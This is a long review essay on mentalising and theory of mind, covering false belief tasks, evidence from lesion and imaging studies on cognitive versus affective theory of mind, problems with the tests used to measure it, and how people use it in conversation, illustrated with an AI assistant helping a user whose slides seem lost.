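# Mentalising in human-machine communication: whether AI systems can work out what people think and feel

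## Mentalising, theory of mind and empathy

Mentalising, or theory of mind, is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, intentions and feelings to someone, and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. In *What makes us social?*, the developmental psychologist Uta Frith (2024) gives the example of John, who takes an umbrella when he goes out because he believes that it is raining, whether or not it is. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes, children and adults for about fifty years. Now that computer programs hold conversations in ordinary language, researchers also ask whether a program can work out what the person typing to it thinks and feels.

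Suppose a user has a job interview in an hour and finds that her slides have vanished. She tells an AI assistant that has access to her files, and it finds a backup copy she doesn't know about. Before it replies, she writes, "It's fine."

Her belief is false, since the slides still exist. Her fear depends on that belief, and most of it would go the moment she saw the backup. Someone who looked only at the disk or only at her message would miss the fear, because the slides are safe and she sounds unworried.

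### Where the terms come from

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videos of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each video, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on one problem, which involved moving heavy cement blocks.

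Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it, but they conceded that this result alone could not prove it. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions, or choosing what she herself would have done in the cage. The result is ambiguous partly because the videos never required the actor to be wrong about anything, so a subject who thinks only about bananas and boxes can give the same answers as one who thinks about the actor's mind.

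When someone acts on a false belief, the belief must explain the action, because the state of the world can't. Bloom and German (2000) give this as the reasoning behind the false belief task, which became the standard test of theory of mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983, and their summary is reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child then has to point to where the character will look on coming back. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of the difference, because when the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they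 had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified the task for use with autistic children. In the new version, the Sally-Anne task, Sally hides a marble and Anne moves it. Frith, Morton and Leslie (1991), in *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder*, report that 16 of 20 autistic children with an average mental age of nine failed, although they could say where Sally had put the marble and that she hadn't seen Anne move it. They suspected that the minority of autistic children who pass such tasks had learned a rule, roughly that people who miss a change act as if they don't know about it, without understanding why. So a pass doesn't show how the subject reached the answer. Bloom and German point out that a failure is also ambiguous, because the child must also follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally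 could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations.

Understanding false belief is one step in a longer progression. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, preschool children in North America and Europe first grasp that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that a belief can be false, and last that a person can feel one thing and show another. In China, Japan and Singapore, the second and third steps are reversed. *Language and Hidden Emotion Understanding in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* places the last step between ages four and six. Understanding the user with the missing slides requires the three hardest steps, because she doesn't know about the backup, she believes something false, and her "It's fine" hides what she feels.

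The word "mentalising" is well over a century old, according to *Mentalising and depression*. Frith says that she and her colleagues invented the term, but presumably they gave it only its modern sense. Psychotherapists then adopted the word and broadened its meaning. In *Mentalization-Based Treatment*, Bateman and Fonagy (2013) define it as the process by which people make sense of each other and themselves in terms of subjective states. They based a treatment on it for borderline personality disorder, a condition that brings unstable moods and relationships, on the theory that these patients often temporarily lose the ability to mentalise when a close relationship comes under strain. In this tradition, the same person can mentalise well when calm and badly in a quarrel. Therapists lapse too, and Bateman and Fonagy advise them to ask patients what they feel rather than tell them what they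 "must" be feeling.

Therapists describe mentalising along several dimensions, one of which is cognitive and affective. *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2025), a study in which psychiatrists graded a chatbot's written profiles of the people it had interviewed, lists others: self and other, internal and external, and implicit and explicit. Therapists use "affective" more broadly than experimental psychologists do, to include having a feeling as well as recognising one.

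Many fields share this vocabulary, so some confusion was likely. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, tried to clear it up with a panel of 45 researchers. Ninety percent accepted a definition of mentalising as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and 66% used the word as a strict synonym of "theory of mind". The panel advised keeping "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that people draw on when they mentalise, and replacing "affective theory of mind" with "mentalizing about affective states". No definition was accepted unanimously, and Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, still treats mentalising and theory of mind as the same thing.

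### Thoughts, feelings and shared feelings

Cognitive theory of mind means inferring what someone believes, knows or intends. In the example, this means concluding that the user thinks her slides are gone, and predicting that she will start making new ones and leave the backup unopened. Affective theory of mind means inferring what someone feels, without necessarily feeling it too. Here, it means concluding that she is frightened. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* makes the same distinction and asks whether the two involve different mental processes, a question for experiments to answer. In this case, at least, the second inference depends on the first, because without the false belief she would have much less to fear.

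Children find it hard to understand that emotions depend on beliefs. *The mysterious emotional life of Little Red Riding Hood* (Harris, de Rosnay and Ronfard, 2014) describes children who accept that the girl expects to find only her grandmother in the cottage, but still say that she feels afraid, even though she doesn't know about the wolf. They infer her emotion from the facts rather than from what she believes. Someone who made the same mistake with the slides would assume that the user is calm because the backup exists, without considering whether the user knows about it.

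Attributions can also be nested. A first-order attribution concerns one person's state of mind, for example that the user believes the slides are gone or that she is afraid. A second-order attribution concerns what one person thinks about another's state of mind, for example that the user believes the assistant also thinks the slides are gone. The inner state can also be a feeling, and *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* gives the pattern "X thinks that Y feels". In the usual second-order test for children, John and Mary each find out that an ice-cream van has moved, but John doesn't know that Mary has found out, and the child has to say where John thinks she will go. The user's "It's fine" involves a third level if she wants the assistant to believe that she feels calm. Premack and Woodruff reckoned that about four levels are enough to make people uncomfortable.

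Recognising an expression is simpler than affective theory of mind. It means labelling a face, a voice or a phrase, such as taking a smile as happiness or "It's fine" to mean that the person is fine. This works when people show what they feel. It fails here because a reader can infer fear from "It's fine" only by considering the interview, the missing file and what the user believes about it. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, report a strong correlation between emotion recognition and theory of mind in people, but also hold that theory of mind takes more than recognising emotions.

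Someone can correctly infer that the user is afraid without sharing her fear or caring about it. Affective empathy means sharing it. Singer sets four conditions: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles someone else's, observing or imagining the other's state brought it on, and the person knows where it came from. A friend who reads the user's message, recognises the fear behind it and feels afraid for her meets all four. If he panicked without recognising that the panic was originally hers, Singer would call that emotional contagion. If her fear became a burden to him and he wanted to get away from it, that would be empathic distress.

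Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help them. It doesn't require feeling the same emotion, so the friend could be calm about the slides and still stop what they were doing to look for them. Older texts also use the term "cognitive empathy", but Quesque and colleagues recommend dropping it because they found that it overlaps so much with mentalising.

### Theory-theory and simulation theory

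There are two classic accounts of how people reach these conclusions. The first, theory-theory, holds that they apply general knowledge about minds. This might include the principles that people don't know about things they haven't seen or heard of, that they fear losing what they need, and that they often play down their fear in front of others. Applied to the user, the first principle implies the false belief, the second implies the fear, and the third gives a reason to discount "It's fine". *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* (Cerniglia, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which children build up this knowledge from experience as their language and powers of representation grow, which would fit their slow progress on false belief tasks. Langley and colleagues allow for a version in which some of the rules are innate. Baron-Cohen goes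 further and argues for a built-in module that matures with little help from the environment. Whatever its origin, a theory can cover people very unlike oneself, but it has to contain a great deal, including the knowledge that job interviews matter and that people bluff.

Simulation theory holds that people need much less theory, because each of them has a working mind to use as a model. They imagine themselves in the other person's situation, reason and react as they would themselves, and attribute the result to the other person. A reader imagines opening a laptop an hour before an interview and finding nothing there, feels some dread, and attributes it to the user. Whether a simulator must have feelings of its own is disputed. Premack and Woodruff had already described something close to simulation under the name "empathy", and they saw how to test it. If Sarah was only imagining herself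 in the cage, the actor's identity should make no difference to her choices. Supporters also point to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Cerniglia and colleagues count them as empirical support for the theory. Setting up the simulation is the hard part, because someone who knows about the backup has to exclude that knowledge, or the imagined user will feel relieved. Simulation theorists can attribute many errors to wrong "pretend inputs", though Perner, a critic of the theory, argues that this explanation fails for an experiment he ran with Deborrah Howes. Choosing the right inputs may also require some theory. Premack and Woodruff noted that to imagine acting as a three-year-old would, one must first know what a three-year-old knows.

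### Language models

An assistant like the one in the example runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in a vast body of writing. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. Much of the text describes people who want, fear and misunderstand things, so keeping track of what they believe could help the network predict it. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, using examples of good replies and reinforcement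 learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

When someone uses the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, change with the input. Each token has a long list of them at every layer, or stage, of the network. Later layers compute their activations from those of earlier layers, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record the activations. For example, they could run the conversation about the slides twice, once with a user who has seen the backup and once with a user who hasn't, and check where the activations differ.

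## Evidence that reading thoughts and reading feelings are separate abilities

Much of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. If people used a single process to infer both beliefs and feelings, an injury that impaired one kind of inference should also impair the other. Researchers look mainly for a double dissociation, in which some patients do badly on a belief task but not on a feeling task, while patients with a different injury show the reverse pattern. The first pattern alone could arise because the belief task is harder, but a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

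### The Yoni task and the first lesion studies

The term "affective theory of mind" goes back at least to Shamay-Tsoory, Tomer and colleagues (2005), in *Impaired "affective theory of mind" is associated with right ventromedial prefrontal damage*. They tested 26 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. Patients with damage to the ventromedial part, which is low down and near the midline, had trouble understanding sarcasm, such as "Don't work too hard!" said to a resting employee, and noticing when a character in a story had committed a faux pas. Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *"Affective Theory of Mind" and the Function of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that this evidence was indirect, because neither task directly measures whether someone understands an emotion.

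Shamay-Tsoory and Aharon-Peretz (2007), in *Dissociable prefrontal networks for cognitive and affective theory of mind*, then tested the patients with two new tasks. The better known is the Yoni task. It grew out of a test for autistic children, described in *Electrophysiological Correlates of Basic and Higher Order Cognitive and Affective Theory of Mind*, in which a cartoon face called Charlie looks at one of four sweets and the child says which one Charlie wants. Yoni is also a cartoon face, shown in the middle of a screen with a picture in each corner. The participant reads an incomplete sentence and picks the picture that completes it. In the harder items, each corner shows another face with its own object.

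| Kind of item | First-order sentence | Second-order sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Affective | Yoni likes … | Yoni likes the fruit that … likes |
| Cognitive | Yoni is thinking of … | Yoni is thinking of the flower that … is thinking of |
| Physical (control) | Yoni is close to … | Yoni has the toy that … has |

The full task has 32 first-order and 66 second-order items, according to *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a guide to tests of this kind. Participants work out the answer from the verb, the direction of the eyes and the shape of the mouth. The faces are neutral in cognitive items and show an emotion in affective items.

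Shamay-Tsoory and Aharon-Peretz compared healthy volunteers with four groups of patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral (upper outer) prefrontal cortex, a mixture of prefrontal areas, or regions further back. The healthy volunteers made fewer errors on items about feelings than on items about thoughts. Patients with ventromedial damage did not show this pattern, and they had the most trouble with items about feelings. Patients with extensive prefrontal damage had the most trouble with items about thoughts. The researchers concluded that the two abilities are "partly dissociable".

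Healthy volunteers have not consistently done better on affective items. In *Cognitive and Affective Processes Associated with Social Biases*, 38 participants did better on the cognitive items. This doesn't invalidate the difference between patients and volunteers who took the same version, but it suggests that the gap between the two kinds of item depends on details of the drawings and instructions. The affective items also provide facial expressions as an extra clue, which patients who read faces poorly would be unable to use even if they understood feelings well. The cognitive items involve no false beliefs, so participants can solve many of them by following a gaze.

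### A double dissociation, but of what?

A year later, Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2008) reported a full double dissociation in *Two systems for empathy*. They tested 11 patients with ventromedial damage, 8 with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus (a fold on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe), 11 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people. Everyone read eight second-order false belief stories, chose one of two words to describe the emotion in each of 52 photographs of eyes, and filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy.

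Patients with ventromedial damage did worse than everyone else on the false belief stories. They also described themselves as less inclined to take another person's perspective, averaging −2.50 on a scale from −14 to 14, compared with 5.10 for healthy people. But they recognised emotions from photographs of eyes about as well as the control groups. By contrast, patients with inferior frontal damage scored normally on the false belief stories and poorly on the photographs.

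The researchers called the two abilities "cognitive empathy" and "emotional empathy". They explained cognitive empathy as "I understand what you feel", which is affective theory of mind, but their only performance test of it was about beliefs. They counted naming the emotion in a photograph as emotional empathy, although a person can do that without sharing the emotion. So the clearest result separates reasoning about beliefs from recognising expressions. It gives little evidence about the harder task of working out what someone feels when their expression is missing or misleading.

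This result also fits poorly with the 2007 study, in which ventromedial damage mostly affected judgements about feelings. Here, patients with damage in the same area failed a test of beliefs but read emotions normally. The difference in tasks may explain this, but if so, the region can't be responsible only for understanding feelings.

The questionnaire is even weaker evidence. Its two emotional scales measure concern for others and anxiety in tense situations, which are closer to compassion and distress than to sharing a feeling. The researchers report lower emotional empathy after inferior frontal damage, but in their table these patients average slightly higher than healthy people on both scales (6.32 against 6.00 for concern, and 0.09 against −0.50 for distress). Either the table or the analysis probably contains a mistake. Also, 20 of the 30 patients had head injuries, which can cause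 diffuse damage that a scan misses. The researchers acknowledge this problem and accept that a double dissociation shows only that two processes can work separately, not that they always do.

### What brain scans add

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses blood oxygen levels to estimate which parts of the brain are working harder. In *Comparing the neural correlates of affective and cognitive theory of mind using fMRI*, Bodden, Kübler and colleagues (2013) gave 60 Yoni items to 30 healthy volunteers in a scanner. The volunteers got 92.5% of the affective items and 90.3% of the cognitive items right, a difference that could be due to chance. Several regions were more active for affective than for cognitive items, including parts of the cingulate cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. No region was significantly more active for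 cognitive items.

This lopsided result would make sense if working out a feeling takes everything that working out a thought takes, and something more. It could equally be that an expressive face gives the brain more to process. The temporoparietal result also makes it harder to assign thoughts and feelings to separate brain areas. Kosakowski and Saxe associate the temporoparietal junction with beliefs and the medial prefrontal cortex with feelings, and they cite a good deal of imaging in support, but here the right temporoparietal junction responded more to feelings.

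*Cognitive and affective theory of mind share the same local patterns* (Corradi-Dell'Acqua, 2014) examined brain activity in finer detail. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and two tasks can raise a region's average activity equally while activating different cubes within it. The study compared these patterns in 46 volunteers who judged other people's beliefs, emotions or pain. In the temporoparietal cortex, the patterns for beliefs and emotions overlapped almost cube by cube, but the pattern for pain did not. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up near the midline, beliefs and emotions produced distinct patterns close to each other. The scans therefore contain evidence for a shared process in the first region and separate processes in the second.

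### A patient without the medial frontal cortex

Brain imaging can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. Bird, Castelli and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind' and cognition*, tested this in G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher. A stroke had destroyed much of her medial frontal cortex on both sides, including many of the areas that earlier scans had linked to theory of mind. Her memory and planning were poor, and she sometimes cooked for her children even though they had all left home.

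Yet G.T. got full marks on stories about double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies. She spotted eight of ten faux pas, which was within the normal range. She clearly differed from other people only in judging embarrassment. In 14 stories where a character accidentally broke a social rule, she thought the character would be embarrassed in 10, compared with an average of 13.3 for healthy people. In one of these stories, Sandra takes a full trolley to a checkout for ten items or fewer without noticing the sign. G.T. argued that Sandra would not be embarrassed because it was an honest mistake.

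G.T. understood what Sandra knew but misjudged what she would feel, which looks like a small separation between the two abilities. I would not put much weight on this, because there were only four stories and a third of the healthy people also thought that at least one character would not be embarrassed. There is stronger support for the conclusion that most of the medial frontal cortex isn't necessary for passing these tests. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* mentions several more patients with damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex and no loss of theory of mind.

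### Stroke patients and their networks

The group behind the 2014 scans later gave similar stories to 40 people who had had a stroke and 24 who hadn't (Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Ronchi and colleagues, 2020, *Deficits in cognitive and affective theory of mind relate to dissociated lesion patterns*). Each person read 48 short stories and, after each one, chose between two answers to a question. Twelve questions were about a character's belief, twelve about an emotion and twelve about physical pain. The other twelve stories had no characters and were about an out-of-date photograph or map. These stories make similar demands on language and memory.

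A stroke can disturb regions far from the damage, so the researchers used scans of 92 healthy people to find areas whose activity normally rises and falls with that of each patient's damaged site, and treated those areas as probably disrupted too. Poor scores on beliefs were associated with disruption of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Poor scores on emotions were associated with disruption of the left anterior insula, a region folded inside the brain that also responds when people share another person's pain or disgust. The researchers found no area associated with both kinds of poor score.

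The separation is not entirely clean. No patient had direct damage at the centre of either prefrontal area, and only one had it at the centre of the insular area. As a group, the patients were not disproportionately bad at any one kind of story. The link between the insula and emotions was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on beliefs, but the link between the prefrontal cortex and beliefs remained significant after they adjusted for scores on emotions.

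One patient, M.S., answered every belief and photograph question correctly but only 8 of the 12 emotion questions. Two others, V.T. and C.C., did badly on the belief and emotion questions but coped with the photograph questions. No patient was reliably impaired on beliefs alone. With 40 patients and the usual 5% threshold, about two would seem impaired on any given kind of story by chance, so M.S.'s result is only suggestive.

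Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require separate systems for thoughts and feelings. To answer a question about a false belief, people must hold back what they know. They may use the same belief to answer a question about an emotion without having to state it. If they are right, the prefrontal cortex matters for reasoning about beliefs because it helps people set their own view aside.

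### Autism and psychopathy

The contrast between autism and psychopathy, which psychologists often cite to support this distinction, shows at most that mentalising is separate from affective empathy. On the usual account, autistic people struggle to work out what others think but still share their feelings, while people with psychopathy understand others well enough to manipulate them but remain unmoved. Even if this account were accurate, it would not separate the cognitive and affective forms of theory of mind, because it describes people with psychopathy as able to read both thoughts and feelings.

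The account is also doubtful for both psychopathy and autism. *Functional Neuroimaging Correlates of Aggression in Psychosis*, a review, describes affective theory of mind itself as impaired in psychopathy. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* challenges the tests that the claim of a deficit depends on, because people who do well on one test often do no better than other people on another.

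In *Characteristics of theory of mind impairment and its relationship with clinical symptoms*, patients with schizophrenia did worse than healthy people on both the cognitive and affective forms of the Yoni task. On first-order items, after adjusting for scores on the physical items, the diagnosis accounted for about 13% of the variation in cognitive scores and 18% in affective scores. There was no sign in the overall analysis that schizophrenia affected one form more than the other.

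### Whether the tests measure theory of mind

All these comparisons assume that each test measures the ability it is named after. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, older children and adults. At every age, scores on one test barely predicted scores on another.

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, one of the most popular for adults, participants see photographs of the area around the eyes and choose which of four words best describes the person's mental state. *Empirical Failures* compares it with Strange Stories, a test in which people explain lies, jokes and other remarks that aren't literally true. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.089, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Scores on one test account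 for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

Noisy tests lower correlations, but noise is unlikely to explain a figure this small. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where a reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error. If both tests had a mediocre reliability of 0.6 and measured exactly the same thing, they would still correlate at 0.6. To bring a perfect relation down to 0.089, both reliabilities would have to be around 0.09, which would make the tests almost useless.

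Strange Stories, which is largely about thoughts, doesn't correlate significantly with the Eyes test, which is closer to feelings. But it doesn't correlate significantly with the Animated Triangles task either. In that task, people watch two triangles move about and interpret them as, for example, coaxing or mocking each other. Strange Stories and Animated Triangles both concern intentions, so scores on them should correlate if people have one ability for reading thoughts and another for reading feelings. The missing correlation with the Eyes test is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

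Some tests may partly measure other skills. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* found a higher correlation, 0.42, between the Eyes test and stories about mental states, but the Eyes test also correlated at 0.35 with stories about physical events. The sample included both children and adults, and adults do better on the Eyes test, which alone could raise both correlations. In Bodden and colleagues' study, Eyes scores correlated with verbal fluency, the number of words a person can produce in a minute under a simple rule. This makes sense because the test requires people to choose between words for subtle states of mind. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, raises the possibility that theory of mind tests partly measure general cognitive ability, and cites Quesque and Rossetti (2020) among those who doubt that the tests measure a single ability.

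The Eyes test is also limited as a measure of affective theory of mind because its photographs come without a story. Participants know nothing about what the person wants or believes, so they can only match an expression to a word. In the faux pas test, participants have to realise both that the listener is hurt and that the speaker didn't know the remark would hurt, so a patient who fails could have missed either. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, a review that calls the split between the two forms "widely accepted", nevertheless treats faux pas tests as affective and false belief tests as cognitive.

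The evidence supports a partial separation between reading thoughts and reading feelings. Some people get feelings wrong while getting beliefs right, and the prefrontal cortex seems to handle the two differently. The claim that they are two self-contained systems is much harder to defend, because they share patterns in the temporoparietal cortex and the region most associated with feelings differs between lesion studies. How separate the abilities are probably depends on the question. Someone can see fear in a person's wide eyes without knowing anything about that person's beliefs, but they need to know something about those beliefs to recognise fear behind the words "It's fine". A person or a program could therefore score well on the Eyes test and still miss the fear behind those words.

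## What mentalising does in human conversation

Recognising that someone is frightened helps in a conversation only if it changes what you say next. People also mentalise to choose their words and to work out what others mean by theirs. Some of these tasks require inferring only what someone believes, while others also require inferring what they feel.

### Choosing what to say

A friend who has seen the backup might tell the user with the missing slides, "Just open the backup." The user would reply, "What backup?" because the friend forgot that she didn't know about it. "I found a copy of your slides" would have worked better. The friend has to keep track of what the user believes, but doesn't need to know how she feels.

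Common ground is the information that speakers can take for granted. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as all the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town in separate emails or in one email to both. Both men know either way, but only the joint email makes it common ground, because only then does each man know that the other knows.

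In principle this goes on forever, since Fred also knows that Barney knows that Fred knows. Many theorists define common ground by this infinite series, but Clark objects that nobody could check it. Even the first four levels contain 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that people rely on a shared basis instead. Here, the basis is the joint message. Both men can see that it went to both of them, so they can treat its contents as common ground without working through the levels.

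Common ground can also come from belonging to the same community, so two doctors who have never met can talk about an "infarction". When people are unsure what they share, they can ask. Clark imagines a visitor to London who asks a stranger, "Are you from around here?" before asking the way to the British Museum.

### Working out what someone means

Speakers leave a great deal unsaid. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines a driver who stands beside a car and says, "I am out of petrol." A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver can work out that the passer-by thinks it may be.

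The philosopher Grice explained this by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate. They try to say as much as the other person needs and no more, to be truthful and relevant, and to speak clearly. The passer-by's remark would be irrelevant if he thought the garage was closed. The driver assumes that the passer-by is cooperating, and so concludes that he thinks the garage is or may be open. The passer-by also expects the driver to be able to work this out. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. To reach it, the driver has to infer what the passer-by believes and intends, but not what he feels.

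A speaker who implies something expects the listener to be able to work it out, but the user who says "It's fine" may hope that nobody will notice her fear. A listener who assumes that she is cooperating fully will believe her.

Understanding sarcasm requires inferences about both beliefs and feelings. In another of Grice's examples, a man whose close friend X has betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." His listeners know about the betrayal, and he knows that they know. They conclude that he can't mean what he said, and that the most obvious alternative is the opposite. This inference depends on beliefs, but a listener who made it and replied, "Yes, you chose badly," would have missed how hurt he was.

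Noticing a faux pas requires working out both what people feel and what they know. In Grice's example, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X "an old bag". After an appalled silence, another guest says the weather has been delightful. The abrupt change of subject implies that nobody should discuss the insult. A guest has to recognise the others' embarrassment and also consider what the speaker knew. If Mrs X's son was in the room, for example, the guest has to ask whether the speaker knew he was there.

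### Repairing a misunderstanding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) analyse a recorded exchange in which Alan stumbles over the end of a question about whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara asks, "Have a car?" He says, "Yeah," and she answers, "No." She seems to have heard the last few words without being sure what he meant by them. By asking about those words, she shows Alan which part went wrong, and she treats the whole question as understood only after he confirms them.

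Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. People continue until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. They look for positive signs, such as "uh huh", continued attention or an answer that fits the question. An answer that doesn't fit can be just as useful, because it reveals a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. His answer shows her that he took the question literally, so she asks where he lives instead.

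Repair mostly concerns beliefs about what the other person has understood, but people can correct mistakes about feelings in the same way. If someone says, "You sound annoyed," the other person can reply, "No, just tired." Repair also reduces how much people have to infer in advance, because a speaker who doesn't know what the listener knows can make a rough attempt and let the listener object. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes speakers who offer a phrase and revise it with the listener until both accept it.

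### Offering comfort or advice

Suppose a woman tells a friend, "I lost my job today," and he replies, "You should update your CV tonight." She answers, "I just wanted to tell someone." The friend may have recognised her distress but misjudged what she wanted. He needed to infer both how she felt and what she wanted, and to recognise that she might want the same advice the next morning.

With the slides, telling the user about the backup should come first, because it would probably relieve her fear faster than sympathy would. Someone who has really lost a job has no false belief to correct. Whether to comfort someone or inform them therefore depends partly on why they feel as they do.

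### How much the ability matters

Children who are better at mentalising tend to be slightly more popular, as we would expect if mentalising does all these jobs. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) combined 20 studies of 2,096 children aged two to ten and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and popularity (0.30 for girls and 0.12 for boys). The popularity scores came from anonymous ratings by classmates and teachers, according to the University of Queensland. If both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of children with above-average theory of mind are also more popular than average, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

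*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve and found an overall correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helping, cooperating or comforting. Tests about emotions predicted this behaviour about as well as tests about thoughts.

The true relationships could be stronger, because unreliable tests lower correlations. But neither result shows that mentalising makes children popular or kind. Popular children may get more practice at understanding others, and children with better language may both score higher on the tests and get along better with other children.

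Among adults, much of the evidence concerns groups. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) reports two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and bargaining. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, so the researchers gave each group a score for "collective intelligence". This score wasn't strongly related to the average or highest intelligence in the group. It was higher in groups whose members were more socially sensitive and shared the talking more equally, and in groups with more women. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the research, *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, says that only social sensitivity was a statistically significant predictor, presumably when the researchers analysed all three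 factors together.

The measure of social sensitivity was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found that it predicted performance equally well in groups that communicated only by text, even though their members could not see each other. The researchers concluded that the test measures a deeper kind of social reasoning. But scores are also linked with verbal fluency, so the test may partly measure skill with words, which would also help people who work together by typing.

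*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' individual skill or the group's composition did. Social perceptiveness helped explain why groups with more women did better. Researchers still disagree about what the score consists of. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found support for three underlying factors.

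### Getting by without much mentalising

Adults who can mentalise don't always do so. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) showed this with a game in which a "director" tells a participant how to move objects around a grid. Some of the objects are hidden from the director. When the director says to move "the tape", he means a cassette tape that both can see, but the participant can also see a roll of tape that the director doesn't know about. Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% did so at least once in four chances. None tried to move the hidden object when it didn't fit the instruction.

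*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) attributes listeners' mistakes to the script that the director had to follow. "The tape" describes the hidden roll of tape better than the intended cassette. Hawkins and Goodman argue that a real speaker who knew that some objects were hidden would be more precise, and that listeners rely on this. When they repeated the game online with the scripted wording, participants chose the hidden object in 43% of cases. When directors could use their own words, this fell to 24%. Independent judges confirmed that the directors' own descriptions fitted the intended objects much better than the hidden ones. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) also argues that speakers help listeners to allow for differences in what each can see, and Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the game reliably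 tests the use of theory of mind.

This weakens Keysar and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Most of the remaining errors involved two hairbrushes or two erasers, which the directors' descriptions often didn't distinguish. Without those items, listeners still chose the hidden object in 11 of 81 cases, or about 14%. (Hawkins and Goodman give 10%, apparently because they divided by all 112 cases.) The director could not have meant an object he didn't know about, however vague his description, so a listener who consistently considered his view would have made none of these errors.

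People often may not need to infer much. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that they usually perceive intentions and emotions directly in what others do, and reason about hidden mental states only when this fails. Habit also reduces the need for inference. Grice admitted that people might cooperate in conversation simply because they learned to as children, although he hoped to find a more rational basis. Commitments can replace inferences too. If Barney says, "I'll feed the cat," Betty can hold him to it without considering what he believes or feels. Routines like these work well, but they can fail when someone says "It's fine" and doesn't mean it, because the routine response would be to move on.

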